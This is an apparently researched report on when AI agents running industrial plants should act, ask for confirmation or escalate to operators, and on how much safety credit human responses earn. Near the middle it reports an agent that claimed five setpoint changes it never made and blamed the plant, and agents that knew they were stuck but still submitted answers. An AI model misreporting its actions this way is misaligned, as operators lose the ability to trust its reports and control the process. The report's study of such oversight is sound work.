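Acting on silence is the same as using a veto window. It is reasonable for a protective step that is easy to undo, such as throttling the wells, where a false alarm loses some production but a missed one could destroy a compressor. It is harder to justify for opening the separator's bypass, because if the level sensor is wrong and the vessel is almost empty, high-pressure gas can escape through the liquid outlet into equipment that isn't built for it. It is harder still to justify for restarting a stopped conveyor, because a technician may be inside. Acting on silence also means that if the network link breaks, the agent treats the lack of a reply as approval.

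Going to a safe state suits hazards that develop quickly and have a simple, well-tested end point. On the separator, the automatic trip should act whether or not the agent has consulted anyone. But each trip stops production and requires a restart, which has its own risks. If the plant trips every time someone is slow to reply, operators will soon approve requests just to keep it running. Stopping some equipment is also unsafe. If an agent switched off a coal mine's main fan because nobody had answered, methane would build up.

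Passing the matter on works when there is time and the next person is more likely to respond. If the operator misses one message in 10 and the supervisor misses one in five, both miss it one time in 50 if the failures are independent, but a large upset can occupy both people at once. Each step also takes time. If each person has two minutes to respond, a message sent to the operator at 2 minutes reaches the supervisor at 4 and a third person at 6, one minute after the alarm. The chain has to end somewhere, so designers must still choose one of the other three defaults for when the last person does not respond.

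### What official guidance recommends

Official bodies recommend both designs, but rarely in enough detail to build from. The clearest recommendation for confirmation is in the agentic AI guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published in May 2026. The agencies advise organisations to prevent agents from executing high-impact actions "without prior human approval", and give system resets and the deletion of critical records as examples of where a person should check. They add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. This is sound, because an agent that could classify its own actions as minor could avoid the approval step.

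The same agencies recommend requiring agents, by default, to "stop and escalate issues to human reviewers" in uncertain situations. But the agencies also explain that developers typically train language models to produce answers that people rate highly, not to identify questions beyond their knowledge. An agent may therefore be wrong without detecting any uncertainty, and so fail to escalate. A site also needs triggers that don't depend on the agent's own assessment, such as a disagreement between two sensors.

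The agencies wrote this guidance for office and business computing, where stopping is usually harmless, and they refer readers to separate principles for AI in industrial control. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that corrects upsets in a live petrochemical plant, like the one at Ruwais, is hard to fit within that limit.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies published in December 2025, says that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, the computers and devices that run physical processes. The agencies reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information.

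The agencies' principles are voluntary and don't define a safety decision. Read narrowly, they would keep language models out of the trip and other automatic safeguards but allow a model to propose throttling the wells, as long as an operator decides. But an operator who approves every proposal within a second has effectively left the decision to the model. An agent that chooses which abnormal readings to escalate is also making safety decisions, mostly by not escalating. A wider reading that covers both cases fits the agencies' reasons better, because invented information is as dangerous when a model filters readings as when it proposes actions.

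For AI that only makes recommendations, CISA and its partners suggest putting the recommendations through the site's existing change management process. Engineers typically review and approve changes before anyone makes them, so this amounts to confirmation. For AI that updates control logic directly, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state to add "human-in-the-loop intervention points". At such a point, the system might hold the update for approval, send an engineer a problem to solve, or display a warning beside a stop button. The agencies don't choose between these options, but they warn that problems can grow before operators notice them.

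They are more definite about failures of the AI itself. Any AI-enabled process should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control, and owners should set thresholds for doing so. This is good advice when the agent has failed, but it helps less when the operator hasn't answered, because manual control needs that same operator. Traditional automation also doesn't help if the fault is in the valve it controls.

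The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile, or tailored set of risk-management practices, for AI in critical infrastructure. Its examples include optimisation systems that degrade gracefully "while alerting human supervisors to take additional measures". This is close to escalation, but an alert is only a notification if nobody has a duty to respond. The note also mentions a compliance-monitoring system with "human-in-the-loop oversight" but doesn't define the term. The planned profile is meant to harmonise definitions of key terms, and "human-in-the-loop oversight" would be a good one to define first.

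Other sources also use "human in the loop" ambiguously. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended keeping a human in the loop to "review, approve and monitor agent actions", but only approval necessarily comes before the action. ISACA, an association for auditors and security specialists, recommends "human-in-the-loop checkpoints" for anything critical to safety or production, then describes them as an override capability. A checkpoint suggests that the agent waits for a person, while an override lets a person interrupt an agent that hasn't waited. In human-factors research, *Beyond Levels of Automation* reserves "in the loop" for people actively engaged in and directly controlling the system, which would exclude an operator who only approves proposals.

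A contract that requires a human in the loop could be met by an operator who approves each change, one who watches a trend, or one who steers the process by hand. A buyer who wants confirmation would do better to specify which actions need approval, who can give it, and what happens if nobody does.

### Proceed, pause and escalate

Some designers sort an agent's actions into three tiers, as Panigrahi (2026) does for factories in *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*. The agent proceeds alone with low-risk actions that it has carried out successfully many times, such as routine maintenance scheduling. It pauses for a quick confirmation before moderately risky or unfamiliar actions. It escalates high-risk or very unfamiliar actions to a person, who reviews them before anything happens.

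Panigrahi, an executive at a company that sells software to manufacturers, argues against sending every action through the same approval gate. He says operators who have to approve every parts order stop reading the requests and then approve a dangerous one by reflex. This is a plausible argument and a good reason for tiers of approval, although he offers no plant data on where the harm begins. He also proposes useful checks, such as tracking how long people take to review escalated items and whether the cases the agent marks as uncertain are the ones that later need correction.

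But Panigrahi's top two tiers are both confirmation, one with a quick review and the other with a careful one. In each, the agent has an action ready and a person decides whether to allow it. The scheme doesn't cover an agent that has found a problem but has no remedy to offer, which is when a site most needs escalation in the sense used here. Panigrahi also doesn't say what happens if nobody replies during the brief pause.

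The scheme also leaves out the risk of waiting. Throttling the wells could count as high-risk because it affects a whole production line, so the agent would hold it for a full review while the separator filled. A site could correct this by rating each action separately for the harm if it is wrong and the harm if it is late. An action that scores high on both needs an automatic safeguard, because it shouldn't depend on a quick human answer.

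The lowest tier has a less obvious problem, because a long record of success is weak evidence about the risk of rare accidents. In the relief valve example, the agent stretched the inspection interval from two years to four, which doubled the chance that the valve is jammed from about 1 per cent to 2. If high pressure makes the valve necessary once every 50 years, it will be jammed when needed about once every 2,500 years, compared with once every 5,000 before. Even at a site with 100 such valves, the first such failure would take 25 years on average. By then the agent would have scheduled hundreds of inspections without incident, and under Panigrahi's rule each one would count as evidence that the agent can safely proceed alone.

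Panigrahi wants operations leaders to be responsible for the thresholds between tiers, because suppliers and IT departments don't know the consequences of a missed escalation on a particular line. That is right for parts orders and schedules. For anything that affects a protection layer, the team responsible for the hazard analysis should also have to agree, because operations leaders are accountable for production lost to false stops and so have a reason to favor fewer stops.

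## When an output must be escalated

Most safety-relevant outputs are correct and need no response. A site identifies the others with triggers, which are conditions under which an output or a situation must be escalated. Every kind of trigger misses some hazards, so a site usually needs several kinds.

### Six kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is subject matter: the site escalates any output that concerns a safeguard, however confident the agent is. A proposal to lengthen a relief valve's inspection interval would go to an engineer, and so would a handover note about the separator's level trip. Where outputs identify equipment by tag number, ordinary software can check the numbers against a list. This trigger misses outputs that weaken a safeguard without naming it, such as the recommendation to run the separator fuller, which mentions only a setpoint. It also misses omissions. To catch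 a handover note that leaves out a bypassed trip, the software has to compare the note with the site's register of bypasses and escalate the note if an open entry is missing.

A measured limit triggers an escalation when a reading crosses a set value, such as 1 per cent methane. Mines use such limits in trigger action response plans, which are tables that link measured triggers to required actions. A measured limit works even if the agent reports nothing, but it depends on the sensor. For example, the reading from a level gauge stuck at halfway never crosses a limit. Several small deviations can also add up to a serious fault without any single reading crossing its limit.

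An agent's stated uncertainty is easy to use for escalation, because the site only has to ask the agent how sure it is and set a cut-off. But this method misses mistakes when the agent is confident in its output. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which three models judged solutions to 100 software tasks, written by agents built on the same models. On average, Gemini 3 Pro gave its agent's solutions a 77 per cent chance of being correct, but only 22 per cent were.

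Disagreement between independent sources is a good trigger for escalation. If a gauge shows a steady level while more liquid flows into the separator than out of it, the operator should hear about it whatever the agent concludes. Agreement between AI models is much weaker evidence. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models for predictions before the work began, the models agreed on 87 per cent of tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. Escalating only when the models disagreed would have missed shared errors on about three-quarters of all tasks. Telling the models to look for bugs in finished work made them disagree more often and made their shared predictions more reliable, though most were still wrong.

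Novelty triggers compare the plant's present state with its past. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built one for a simulated chemical plant. It learned the normal pattern of 42 measurements and controller outputs from about 3,000 samples, and it fired when the pattern left its normal range for three half-minute samples in a row. Such a detector can react to a fault that nobody has defined in advance. But it will also react to harmless changes, such as a new feedstock, and it misses hazards that leave the 42 signals looking normal, such as a valve that has jammed shut but isn't yet needed.

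The sixth trigger is rejection of the agent's plan by an independent checker, which is separate software that tests each proposal before it is carried out. This trigger only works if the agent proposes something. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) compares two types of checker. A rule-based checker can confirm almost instantly that a valve exists and that a step is allowed, but it can't check whether the cooling system can reach the temperature the agent has asked for. A simulation can, but it takes longer.

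### What an escalation is worth

Behind all six triggers is a comparison between the harm an escalation might prevent and the attention it uses up. A site should escalate an output when

p × H × a > c

where p is the probability that there is a real hazard, H is the harm to expect if nobody responds, a is the chance that the person averts it, and c is the cost of the person's attention.

Suppose a gas release at the separator would cost $10 million, including the monetary value of injuries. The trip stops 99 out of 100 such accidents, so the expected harm from an unnoticed rise in level is $100,000. Suppose also that an operator who gets the message would avert the harm half the time, and that the time spent reading and checking it is worth $20. The site should then escalate whenever the chance of a real hazard is above 1 in 2,500.

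If the trip is out of service, the expected harm is the full $10 million and the threshold falls to 1 in 250,000. Nobody can estimate such a small probability for a single message, so it is sensible to escalate without an estimate. The best argument for the subject-matter trigger is that a mistake about a safeguard changes the right threshold for every hazard the safeguard covers, and nobody will know that it has changed.

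*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves a simpler version of the rule for an agent whose confidence is accurate. If a wrong action is R times as bad as asking, the best policy is to ask whenever confidence is below 1 − 1/R. At R = 4, the agent should ask when it is less than 75 per cent sure. In a plant, R could easily be 1,000, which puts the threshold at 99.9 per cent. The paper also proves that losses rise with any steady bias in the agent's confidence. At the 99.9 per cent threshold, an agent that overstates its confidence by one percentage point would act alone when its real chance of error was as high as 1.1 per cent, 11 times the 0.1 per cent limit.

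That version has no term for the chance that the person averts the harm (a), because it defines the human's answer as correct. In a plant, this chance can determine whether to escalate. If nobody can act before the harm occurs, a is zero, and the site needs an automatic safeguard instead of an escalation.

### Why most escalations turn out to be false

Hazards are rare, so even good triggers produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 involves a hazard, and the triggers escalate 95 per cent of the hazardous outputs and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 outputs, 100 involve a hazard, and the triggers escalate 95 of these. They also escalate 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless outputs. Of the 2,093 escalations, only about 1 in 22 involves a hazard.

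An operator who checks 21 false escalations for each real one may reasonably start to expect the next one to be false. The site can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it then misses more hazards. The table shows this trade-off, assuming that each output gets a danger score and that the scores of hazardous and harmless outputs follow two bell curves of equal width. The counts are per 100,000 outputs, and the last column assumes 500 outputs a shift.

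| Hazards escalated | Harmless outputs escalated | Hazards missed | Total escalations | Share that are real | Escalations per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% | 20 | 290 | 1 in 4 | 1 or 2 |
| 95% | 2% | 5 | 2,090 | 1 in 22 | 10 |
| 99% | 8.5% | 1 | 8,600 | 1 in 87 | 43 |
| 99.9% | 27% | 0.1 | 27,200 | 1 in 270 | 136 |

Moving from 95 to 99 per cent catches four more hazards but adds about 6,500 escalations, or roughly 1,600 per hazard. At $20 per escalation, each additional hazard caught costs about $32,000. In the separator example, catching a hazard is worth $50,000 because the operator averts half of an expected $100,000 loss, so the lower threshold is worthwhile. Moving to 99.9 per cent would cost over $400,000 per additional hazard caught, which is worthwhile only when the trip is out of service.

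This assumes that the operator responds as well to 43 escalations a shift as to 10. At 95 per cent detection and a 50 per cent chance of averting each detected hazard, the operator averts 47.5 hazards out of 100. If the heavier load cuts that chance to 47 per cent, the operator averts only 46.5 at 99 per cent detection, so the more sensitive trigger makes the plant slightly less safe. The $20 for the operator's attention is therefore a minimum, because most of the harm comes from other hazards that a busy operator misses. A better sensor or a second source of data is usually a better investment than a lower threshold, because it can reduce both misses and false alarms.

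### Methods that learn when to defer

Selective prediction is one of several methods for deciding which cases a model should leave to a person. The model answers only when its confidence is above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off reduces mistakes among the answers it gives but leaves more cases for people.

Learning to defer also takes the person's mistakes into account. Developers train the system on cases for which they have the model's answer, the human expert's answer and the correct answer. The system can then learn to send an engineer the cases that the engineer handles better, even some where the model is fairly confident. This data is hard to get, since few sites have hundreds of rare faults with their engineers' answers on record. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) add in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* that existing methods assume people perform equally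 well however many cases they have already handled. Their method includes a fatigue curve, and it outperformed the older ones on several datasets.

Conformal prediction produces a list of possible answers instead of a single one, with a guarantee about how often the list will contain the right answer. Suppose engineers have 1,000 past faults whose causes they know. They run the model on each fault to score the possible causes, then choose a cut-off that the true cause's score passed in 90 per cent of cases. For a new fault, the model lists every cause that passes the cut-off. The agent goes ahead if the list has one entry and escalates if it has several or none. On average, the list will contain the true cause about 90 per cent of the time, however good or bad the model is. *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (2025) applies the method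 to faults in industrial bearings.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that if someone shuffled the old and new cases together, nobody could tell which were which. This assumption often fails in plants, because catalysts age, seasons change and new wells come into production. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* reports a test on kidney disease in which the lists contained the right answer for only 22 to 25 per cent of patients from a new population, against a target of 90 per cent. Two of the models still gave a single answer for nearly every patient. Under the rule that one entry means go ahead, they would have escalated almost nobody, despite being wrong about three-quarters of the time.

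It is also hard to predict which models a shift will damage. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) covers eight supply-chain tasks during the first months of COVID-19. The loss of coverage ranged from under 1 per cent to over 70 per cent. Standard tests detected the shift in all eight tasks, but their results were almost unrelated to how badly each model failed. A novelty trigger may therefore correctly detect a change in conditions without indicating whether the change matters.

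Correcting for the shift can make a model abstain too often. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), a corrected version of conformal prediction abstained on up to 76 per cent of data points. On a plant, that rate would send most of the work back to the operator. The same benchmark identifies the most dangerous shift as one that the model's inputs do not reveal. For example, some level gauges sense the weight of the liquid, so they read too low when a new well delivers lighter oil. The readings look normal, but the vessel is fuller than they indicate.

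Conformal prediction can also fail on rare hazards even when the data don't shift, because its guarantee is an average over all cases. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that this guarantee doesn't hold for each class separately. If 1 case in 1,000 is a hazard, a system could miss every hazard and still be right 99.9 per cent of the time. A site that uses conformal prediction should check coverage for the dangerous faults separately, which again requires enough examples of them.

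### How well agents know when to ask

An agent built on a language model can also stop during a task and ask for help on its own. Several experiments in 2026 tested this, mostly on software and office tasks. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) used 300 programming and database tasks, each with several pieces of information removed or made unclear. The agents could ask a simulated colleague who had the answers. With complete information, the agents solved 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to work out what to ask, they solved 4 to 24 per cent.

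On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14 per cent of the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. It asked about 61 per cent of them, and 54 per cent of its questions were relevant. But in 45 per cent of one class of its failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and still submitted an answer. An agent may therefore detect a problem without escalating it.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task the agent should act, and in the other a small change means it should refuse or ask. The best model got both versions right for 59.5 per cent of the pairs. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average of 28 per cent, which suggests that agents may do badly in cases like the separator's frozen gauge. The models were no more careful when an action would change something than when they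 only had to write a report. Where the warning sign appeared partway through a task, 74 per cent of the failures came after the agent had received it in a tool's reply.

Models also differ in the level of confidence at which they act instead of escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict human decisions, such as loan approvals, and then choose whether to act on each prediction or escalate it. Qwen3.5-9B tended to act even when its answer was only slightly more likely than not to be right, while GPT-5-nano tended to escalate unless its accuracy was at least about 91 per cent. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. A vendor that replaces an agent's model could therefore change a site's escalation threshold without anyone at the site deciding to.

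Training helps. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a model to calculate the expected cost before choosing, and it then made the right choice almost every time, including on a kind of task it had not seen. However, the prompts told the model how accurate its prediction was likely to be, and without that information its score fell to about 84 per cent. The model applied the threshold rule very well but couldn't reliably estimate the probability that the rule needs.

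*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) deals with that probability directly. Training in a simulated household cut the average gap between an agent's confidence and its success rate from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Confidence scores can also have a small average gap and still be useless. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that always states its overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but gives no clue about which answers are wrong, which a site needs to know more than the average.

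The models in these tests are older than the strongest ones available in December 2026, which may do better. But models can get better at completing tasks without getting better at asking for help. Across the versions that Liu and colleagues compared, the Claude and Gemini families became better at abstaining, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek completed more tasks but abstained less reliably.

### Fault recovery in simulated plants

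*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, July 2025), from Imperial College London, tests agents on industrial faults, with a checker between the agent and the equipment. Models received random maps of 4 to 25 operating states and had to find a path from a faulty state to normal operation. A program checked each path and rejected any that used a forbidden step, and the model could try again up to five times. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid path, usually in 2 to 4 seconds. A small Llama model succeeded on only 30 per cent of the largest maps. Ordinary route-finding software solves these puzzles perfectly, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would handle real faults.

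A second test used two small laboratory heaters, one cooled by a fan. The agent had to hold their average temperature steady. With GPT-3.5, it was off by about 1.0 degree on average, against 0.8 for a conventional controller. Each decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. The heaters kept running on the previous command during that time, so the readings in the prompt went out of date and the agent needed more attempts.

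*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, June 2026) moved to simulations of a four-tank mixing unit and a stirred-tank reactor. The agent received the name of the fault and proposed a recovery. The checker simulated the proposal and tested the result against the plant's interlocks and operating limits. The table shows successes out of 10 runs.

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
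|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit: pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit: weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing unit: clogging | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit: sensor fault | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing unit: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surface | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly shut | 10 | 4 |

Runs took 33 to 52 seconds on average, which would fit easily into the six minutes between the separator's alarm and its trip. With the stuck cooling valve, however, GPT-4o-mini failed every run in which the checker rejected its first proposal, because it kept making proposals that could not work. Feedback corrected occasional slips but not a misunderstanding of the fault. The agents also did not have to identify the fault first, as a real agent would. Vyas and colleagues note that a simulation can only test a plan against faults that somebody has modelled.

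In the most demanding test, from November 2026, Vyas and Mercangöz simulated a reactor and distillation column with 22 alarms and 11 automatic interlocks. They ran 20 fault scenarios with four models and five ways of checking the models' actions. Without an agent, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop. With checked agents, three of the models cut this to between 5 and 8. The fourth, a small Llama model, had 13 stops when its commands were only tested for validity and 7 with fixed rules. It had 15 when a second copy of the same model judged its proposals, so a checker that shares the agent's weaknesses can lead to more stops than having no checker.

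These experiments are less helpful on what to do when no plan passes. Vyas and Mercangöz wrote in 2025 that control would go to a conservative fallback or a human operator, but in their tests the program used the last path or the best available heater setting. In the June 2026 experiment, an automatic safety fallback took over. In the November experiment, most checkers allowed up to four proposals and then took no new action. None of the experiments measured what happens when the agent calls a person.

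In four of the November scenarios, all with a loss of condenser cooling, none of the single actions tested could have saved the run. An operator might have seen other options, such as sending someone to the cooling-water pump. Repeated rejection of an agent's plans is good evidence that it can't handle the fault, so the agent should call a person as well as start the fallback. It should call early, because each retry uses up time and adds to the risk that a bad plan is accepted. If a checker wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad plans, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that offers four bad plans in a row has an 18.5 per cent chance of getting one accepted.

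### Who should decide what to escalate

Either the agent itself or fixed rules outside it can decide what to escalate. The case against leaving it to the agent starts from the fact that an agent can escalate its own mistake only if it detects that it may have made one. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) expresses this mathematically. In its model of an agent that can hand over to a stronger one, the excess cost depends on how well calibrated the agent's estimate of success is, and confident mistakes are the main limit.

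Agents also often fail to detect their own mistakes, but this may not remain true. Most of the evidence comes from office and software tasks, the models are improving, and training has already produced large gains. An argument for escalation based only on today's failure rates will have to be reviewed every year.

An agent's mistake and its failure to escalate often have the same cause. An agent that mistakes a frozen gauge for a steady level has no reason to doubt its conclusion. Suppose an agent misdiagnoses 1 fault in 20 and overlooks 1 warning sign in 10 overall. If the two errors were independent, the agent would misdiagnose and fail to escalate 1 fault in 200. If the misdiagnosis hides the warning sign, the figure is close to 1 in 20. However good the model becomes, multiplying the rates understates the risk, as it does for two safeguards that share a sensor.

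The argument also assumes that the outside rules don't share that cause of failure, and sometimes they do. A rule that reads the same frozen gauge will fail along with the agent. A rule that relies on the agent's account of its own actions is worse. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) reports live runs on an industrial equipment system in which agents could change setpoints only through a safety layer. In one run, the agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five setpoint changes, four of them with values it said it had read back. It twice found that the setpoint had not moved, and both times it blamed the plant. Escalation rules should therefore read the instruments and the command log directly, and the message to the operator should include those readings as well as the agent's explanation.

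Given independent data, the argument is sound, and the agent should have no power to suppress an escalation that the rules require. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing the advice of industrial language models, takes the same approach. Fixed checks outside the model cover evidence, hazards, authority, procedure and predicted consequences, and a good result on one can't make up for failing another. A model can't gain authority by claiming that the situation calls for it. "Verify", "hold" and "escalate" all count as valid answers, and in one test case the model has to escalate because it lacks the authority to act. However, people have to write the checks for each plant, and so far the framework covers only two simulated units.

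The most serious objection to fixed rules is that they miss hazards their writers didn't think of. A language model can sometimes respond sensibly to an event that no rule describes. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), agents facing events outside the written procedure chose reasonable responses, such as an emergency stop or an alert to the operator. An emergency stop isn't always safe, as the coal mine's main fan showed, but an alert to the operator usually is.

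A site can use both the rules and the agent's judgment, with the rules setting a minimum that the agent can add to. Suppose the rules catch 80 hazards out of 100 and the agent would flag 60, independently of the rules. If either can trigger an escalation, together they catch 92. If the agent can veto the rules, only the 48 hazards that both flag are escalated, fewer than the rules would catch alone.

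Adding the agent's escalations also adds its false alarms. If the rules and the agent each flag 1 per cent of harmless outputs, the operator has nearly twice as many false alarms to check as with the rules alone. A site can limit this extra work by putting the agent's additional escalations in a separate queue with a limit per shift, behind those that the rules require. Some real warnings will then wait, so an engineer should review the overflow every day. If the agent is repeatedly right about the same kind of problem, the engineer can write a rule for it so that the site no longer depends on the agent to notice it.

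## Whether a person can respond in time

An escalation can reach the right person and still fail to prevent harm, because the person may be busy, misread the problem or have too little time. The rule for deciding what to escalate combines these factors into one number, a, the chance that the person averts the harm. Process engineers already estimate this chance for ordinary alarms, using a method that has strict conditions on its use. A site can apply the same conditions to an AI agent's escalations.

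### The person as a protection layer

The usual method is layer of protection analysis. Engineers take one accident scenario from the hazard analysis and estimate how often its initiating event, such as a valve failure, will occur. They multiply that frequency by each protection layer's probability of failure on demand, the chance that the layer won't work when needed. If the result is higher than the company tolerates, the site needs another layer or a better one.

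Suppose the separator's gas outlet closes by mistake once in ten years. Gas keeps arriving and the pressure rises. An alarm sounds, and the operator should shut off the wells. If the operator fails to, the relief valve should open. For simplicity, assume there is no automatic trip for pressure. If the operator fails 1 time in 10 and the relief valve 1 time in 100, the chance that the vessel bursts in a given year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The operator's response cuts the risk by a factor of 10, which engineers call the credit for the response.

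Safety assessments usually treat an operator's response to an alarm as reducing risk by a factor of 10. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives 0.1 as the typical chance that an operator fails to take the correct action in a well-designed system. It allows 0.01 at best, and only where a site has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps checking them. *Getting the most from your safety alarms* (Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands) reports that the example figures in IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems, also give a 0.1 chance that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm. But the same examples put the chance of human failure under stress at 0.5 to 1.0, which would make the operator almost useless as a safeguard. An alarm during a plant upset is stressful, so a site can't take the 0.1 figure for granted.

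*Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* describes a 2013 survey of over 200 safety practitioners around the world. Some companies assumed that alarms did not reduce risk at all, while others assumed that they reduced it by a factor of up to 100. For the same separator and operator, the estimated frequency of a burst vessel would therefore range from once in 1,000 years to once in 100,000 years.

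### Classes of alarm

The more risk reduction a site claims for an alarm, the more it has to do to keep the alarm and the operator's response reliable. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* gives four example classes.

| What the alarm is for | Class |
|---|---|
| Equipment reliability or availability | General alarm |
| Product quality | General alarm, with exceptions such as pharmaceutical plants |
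| Safety, with a claimed credit of up to 10 | Highly managed alarm |
| Safety, with a claimed credit above 10 | Highly managed alarm that also counts as a safety instrumented system |

A highly managed alarm needs extra documentation, training, maintenance and testing. A site that wants to count an agent's escalation as a safeguard should expect to do at least as much for it.

Claiming a risk reduction factor of more than 10 is much harder. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, requires a *Safety Related Alarm* to be designed to at least the lowest of the four safety integrity levels, which grade the reliability of safety equipment. The whole function, including the operator's action, must fail less than 1 time in 10. If the warning comes from an agent, the agent is part of that function. HSE notes that the requirements are stricter for parts whose behaviour is not well defined,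 and a language model's behaviour is about as poorly defined as any component's.

Until recently, safeguards with a credit of 10 or less had no consensus standard of their own. The American standard ANSI/ISA-84.91.03, published in late 2025, covers the instrumented ones, according to Processing's *ISA-84.91.03*. It sets expectations for testing them, controlling changes and managing bypasses. Whether it covers an alarm that needs a person to complete the response is less clear, although an earlier standard in the same series counts safety alarms among a plant's safeguards. Compliance is voluntary, but Kevin Klein of Chevron, who co-chairs the committee, expects investigators to use the standard as a benchmark after accidents.

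The credit applies to the whole chain, which HSE defines as the sensor, the alarm display, the operator and the equipment the operator uses. Suppose an agent detects 95 per cent of dangerous rises in level, the network and screen deliver 99 per cent of its messages, the operator responds correctly to 90 per cent of those, and the valve works 99 per cent of the time. The whole chain then works about 84 per cent of the time and fails about 1 time in 6, which is too often for a credit of 10, where the limit is 1 failure in 10. For the chain to meet that limit, the operator could fail no more than about 1 time in 30.

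### What a credited response requires

William Bridges, a process safety consultant, gives the most detailed conditions in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (2017). He requires the response to be independent of the other safeguards and of the initiating event. If an operator's own mistake started the upset, that operator's correction doesn't count as a safeguard, because whatever caused the mistake, such as fatigue or bad instructions, may still be present.

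The action must also be feasible. If it involves turning a valve, the operator has to be strong enough to turn it, and the valve has to work. The operator also has to be out of danger by the time the action is complete. Operators need a written troubleshooting guide and regular practice. The site must collect evidence that operators respond correctly, and audit that evidence after about a year and then typically every five years.

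Bridges also says the maximum allowable response time should normally be no more than half the process safety time. It should be over 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and over 10 minutes if someone has to go into the plant. If the process doesn't allow that long, the site should use an automatic safeguard instead.

He allows 5 minutes of the response time for deciding what to do when the signal is clear and the process simple, and 10 minutes when the operator has to work out the cause. He gives no credit for the response to a novel fault, however long the operator has. Yet unusual faults that no alarm designer foresaw are among the best reasons to have an AI agent. An agent may well find such a fault and an operator may well fix it, but the site can't count on that in its safety calculation.

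The 10-minute figure comes from older estimates for nuclear control rooms, which put the chance of a correct diagnosis at 90 per cent after 10 minutes and 99 per cent after 40. Nuclear operators practise far more than most. Bridges cites one nuclear plant that sets aside about 60 hours a year for each operator to demonstrate responses to critical alarms. A chemical plant that uses the 10-minute figure without the same practice is probably being optimistic.

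### Evidence from drills

Bridges reports drills at three chemical sites, in Malaysia, Canada and the United States. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm, then timed the response. Every operator took the right action within the allowed time. The drills each took less than 15 minutes, and staff came to like them.

These results are encouraging, but they don't test the first step, noticing the alarm, because the operator is handed a card. Drills are also calmer than real upsets, and Bridges suggests doubling the observed error rate to allow for stress.

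The number of drills also matters. Operators who fail 1 time in 10 would still pass 29 drills in a row about 5 per cent of the time, so a site needs at least 29 straight passes to be reasonably confident of a credit of 10. If it doubles the drill error rate to allow for stress, it needs 59. A credit of 100 requires about 300, even without the stress adjustment. Few sites are likely to have that many straight passes for any one type of response, which is a good reason to distrust the higher credit.

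Drilling every operator on every response takes a lot of time but is possible. In Bridges's example, a unit with 20 operators and 130 credited responses has 2,600 combinations. At 10 minutes each, testing them all once a year takes about 430 hours, or 22 hours per operator. If the responses are similar enough to treat as one group, testing a random sample of 131 combinations reduces this to about an hour per operator.

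When an agent writes its own messages, nobody can list in advance everything it might report. The site can still define a few standard escalations, such as "more liquid entering the separator than leaving", each with a fixed format and response, and drill them. It would claim credit only for these and treat the agent's other warnings as a bonus.

Where drill data is lacking, Bridges estimates the failure rate with a formula. It starts from 0.0008, the rate for a task that someone practises several times a day, and multiplies it by a factor for each poor condition. In his example, slight fatigue doubles the rate, the lack of rules for spoken communication triples it, and practising only twice a year multiplies it by about 16. The result is just under 0.1, so the response gets credit. With only one practice a year, the rate rises to about 0.13 and the response no longer gets credit.

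Yet elsewhere Bridges suggests that one drill per alarm per year may be enough because practising one alarm also helps with similar ones. The formula is too rough to settle a difference that small, and is more useful for showing which conditions raise the failure rate most. Having barely enough time, for instance, multiplies the rate by 10, which by itself would eliminate the credit in his example.

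### How far the standards agree

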